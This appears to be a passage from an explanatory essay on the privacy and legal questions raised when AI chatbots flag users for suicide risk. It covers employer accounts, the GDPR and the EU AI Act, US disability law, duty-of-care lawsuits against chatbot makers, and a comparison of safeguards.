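In August 2025, nine current and former Lawrence students sued the district for violating their privacy and press freedom. *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) reports that the district has since switched from Gaggle to a similar service without announcing it. A federal judge ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 in legal fees for delaying the release of records, including records about the switch. The trial on the main claims is due in January 2027.

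### When the employer provides the chatbot

Like a school account, a work account belongs to an institution that may be able to read what users write and has power over them. Many lawyers, doctors and engineers use AI mainly through work accounts. OpenAI offers employers on its Enterprise plan a tool for exporting staff conversations to meet legal and record-keeping requirements, so a message to the chatbot can reach the employer even if no classifier flags it.

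An alert to an employer would recreate the fear that keeps pilots from telling their medical examiners the truth. As described earlier, people deciding whether to disclose a problem weigh the benefit of help against the chance of exposure and the loss it would bring, and even a small chance can deter them. If a pilot values an evening's conversation with a chatbot at $100, and exposure would cost him $150,000 in lost pay, a chance of more than 1 in 1,500 is enough to keep him silent. He would also have to trust the company's estimate of that chance, and most people in his position would assume they would be exposed.

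OpenAI's help page doesn't explain why Trusted Contact is unavailable in work accounts. The exclusion means employees don't have to wonder whether the "contact" is the human resources department. But the feature could work without involving the employer. A user could name a friend in a setting that administrators can't see, and OpenAI could send any notice directly to that friend.

Employers have a legitimate interest when other people are in danger. A hospital would want to know if a surgeon wrote that she was operating drunk, and it already has ways to investigate impairment. Suicidal thoughts are not evidence of impairment in a surgeon who still operates safely. A hospital that uses one classifier to detect both will find it hard to persuade staff that it treats the two differently.

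### European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to health data, which includes information that reveals a person's mental health. The EU's highest court has held that this protection also covers facts that can be inferred from other information. A flag that marks a user as a possible suicide risk would therefore very likely count as health data, even if the flag is wrong.

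Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies. Three matter most here:

- **Explicit consent.** The user agrees to this specific use. Regulators doubt that employees can consent freely to monitoring by an employer, because refusing may have consequences.
- **Vital interests.** A company may act to protect someone's life, but only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. This could cover a user who has stopped responding during an emergency. It is a poor basis for scanning the messages of millions of people whom the company could simply ask.
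- **Occupational medicine.** Health professionals bound by secrecy may assess whether an employee is fit to work. This could cover a company doctor but not a manager with a dashboard.

A company also needs one of the general legal grounds for processing any personal data. For trusted contacts' details, OpenAI relies on its legitimate interest in providing safety features and, in exceptional cases, on vital interests. Legitimate interest alone would not be enough for the user's health data.

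Since February 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban mostly does not cover a classifier that looks for despair in employees' chats, because the Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. The European Commission interprets the ban the same way in its February 2025 guidelines. Under those guidelines, the ban covers a workplace assistant that infers distress from an employee's voice or typing rhythm, but not one that analyzes only the words they type.

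The medical and safety exception is narrow. According to the guidelines, it doesn't cover general monitoring of workplace stress or workplace systems for detecting burnout or depression. The guidelines don't bind courts, which could read the ban more broadly or more narrowly. A text classifier that evaluates workers' behavior could also fall under the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying those rules and amending parts of the GDPR, but not lifting the ban on inferring emotions.

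For text, the GDPR is stricter than the AI Act. An employer in Paris that used a classifier to scan its staff's chats for signs of depression would probably comply with the AI Act's ban but still break data protection law.

### US law on employers

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) allows employers with at least 15 workers to ask about a current employee's disability or require a medical examination only if doing so is job-related and necessary for the business. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) interprets this to mean that the employer must reasonably believe, based on objective evidence, that a medical condition will impair the employee's ability to do the job or make the employee a direct threat. Its regulations define a direct threat as a significant risk of substantial harm to the employee or others that reasonable accommodation can't remove.

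Scanning every employee's chats for signs of mental illness would be hard to fit within that rule, because the employer would have no prior evidence about anyone. Whether the scan counts as a medical inquiry is unsettled. The EEOC treats a psychological test as a medical examination if it is designed to reveal a mental disorder, and a suicide risk classifier has a similar purpose. An employer could argue that it asked nothing and only read what employees chose to write on its own system.

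The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to keep medical information they obtain through examinations and inquiries in separate, confidential files. Several courts have held that this duty doesn't cover medical information an employee volunteers. A lawyer who tells her firm's chatbot about her depression, unprompted, may therefore have less protection than one who answers a company doctor's questions.

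Flagging a user can itself have legal consequences. *The Unintended Consequences of Self-Harm Monitoring Software* (The Regulatory Review, 2022) summarizes legal scholars' argument that a school that flags a student for self-harm is treating the student as having a disability and may owe them protection against discrimination. The ADA likewise protects employees whose employer wrongly believes they are disabled. A firm that took a lawyer off a major case because of a false alarm could therefore face a discrimination claim.

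### The duty-of-care argument

Lawsuits, by contrast, put pressure on chatbot makers to intervene when they detect signs of crisis. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. According to their complaint, the company's moderation system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, yet nobody intervened. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

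The parents' argument is strong. A company that can see a danger, scans for it and profits from the conversation is in a different position from a passing stranger. The privacy objection is also weaker once software has read and scored the messages, because the company then only has to decide whether to use the results. Many people in crisis want someone to notice, and a company that monitors them without responding gives them neither privacy nor help.

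US law is less clear. People generally have no duty to rescue someone they did not endanger, but courts have traditionally made exceptions for special relationships, such as a hospital's with its patients. Families suing chatbot makers therefore also argue that the chatbot is a defective product that made the danger worse. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's negligence and product liability claims to proceed against Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle that case and several others, so the Florida case will not produce a final ruling on what a chatbot maker owes its users.

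How courts define any duty to protect users will affect how companies monitor them. A company that is liable only for dangers it knew about has a reason not to look. Making it liable for any danger a reasonable company would have found removes that reason. But a company that considered only its legal costs would then send too many alerts, because a death after missed warning signs can lead to a large lawsuit, while a user embarrassed by a needless alert rarely sues. A duty to respond well in the conversation itself would avoid much of this problem, because a better reply doesn't reveal the user's condition to anyone else.

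### Comparing safeguards

Companies can reduce the cost to privacy in several ways, each of which gives something up.

| Safeguard | What it protects against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Discovering afterward that someone was reading | Some users avoid the words that trigger a review |
| Short retention | Leaks, subpoenas and later misuse | Less history for spotting a gradual decline |
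| Separation from the employer | Loss of work or a license | The employer can't act on a danger to others |
| Minimal content in alerts | Exposure of private details | The recipient can't judge how urgent it is |
| A way to contest a flag | Lasting harm from a mistake | Staff time, and some true cases will deny the risk |

For people who hide their decline to protect a career, keeping the system separate from their employer is the most important safeguard, because it removes the loss they fear. Other safeguards can't replace it. Even if an alert contains almost no detail, a manager who receives it learns that a suicide detection system has flagged someone. European peer support programs and the voluntary track of US physician health programs already separate help from employment, except when someone is a danger to others. An AI deployer could adopt the same separation and exception, provided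 it described the exception precisely.

Notice of monitoring works only if people see it. Samaritans Radar gave no notice to the people it monitored, and a sentence deep in the terms of service is little better. ChatGPT's warning before a trusted contact is notified is more useful, because OpenAI states that without it no reviewer will see the conversation and no notification will be sent. A user who has read that statement can infer from the absence of a warning that neither has happened.

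A company can't always keep a promise to delete data soon after collecting it. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright lawsuit, and the order stood for several months. A company can reduce this risk by storing less to begin with. It could keep a short-lived note that a concern arose, as OpenAI does with its safety summaries, instead of a permanent risk score attached to a name.

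How users can contest a flag has received the least attention. OpenAI's help page explains how a trusted contact can decline or give up the role, but it describes no way for a user to dispute a reviewer's decision or have OpenAI send a correction. The notice sent to the contact does include a warning that it may not reflect what the user is feeling. In Europe, the GDPR gives people a right to see their data and have errors corrected, but this can take a month, and the trusted contact will have read the message within a minute. A quick correction would be easy to offer the novelist whose draft alarmed her sister, but harder to offer safely to the surgeon, who would ask for one whether or not the flag was right.
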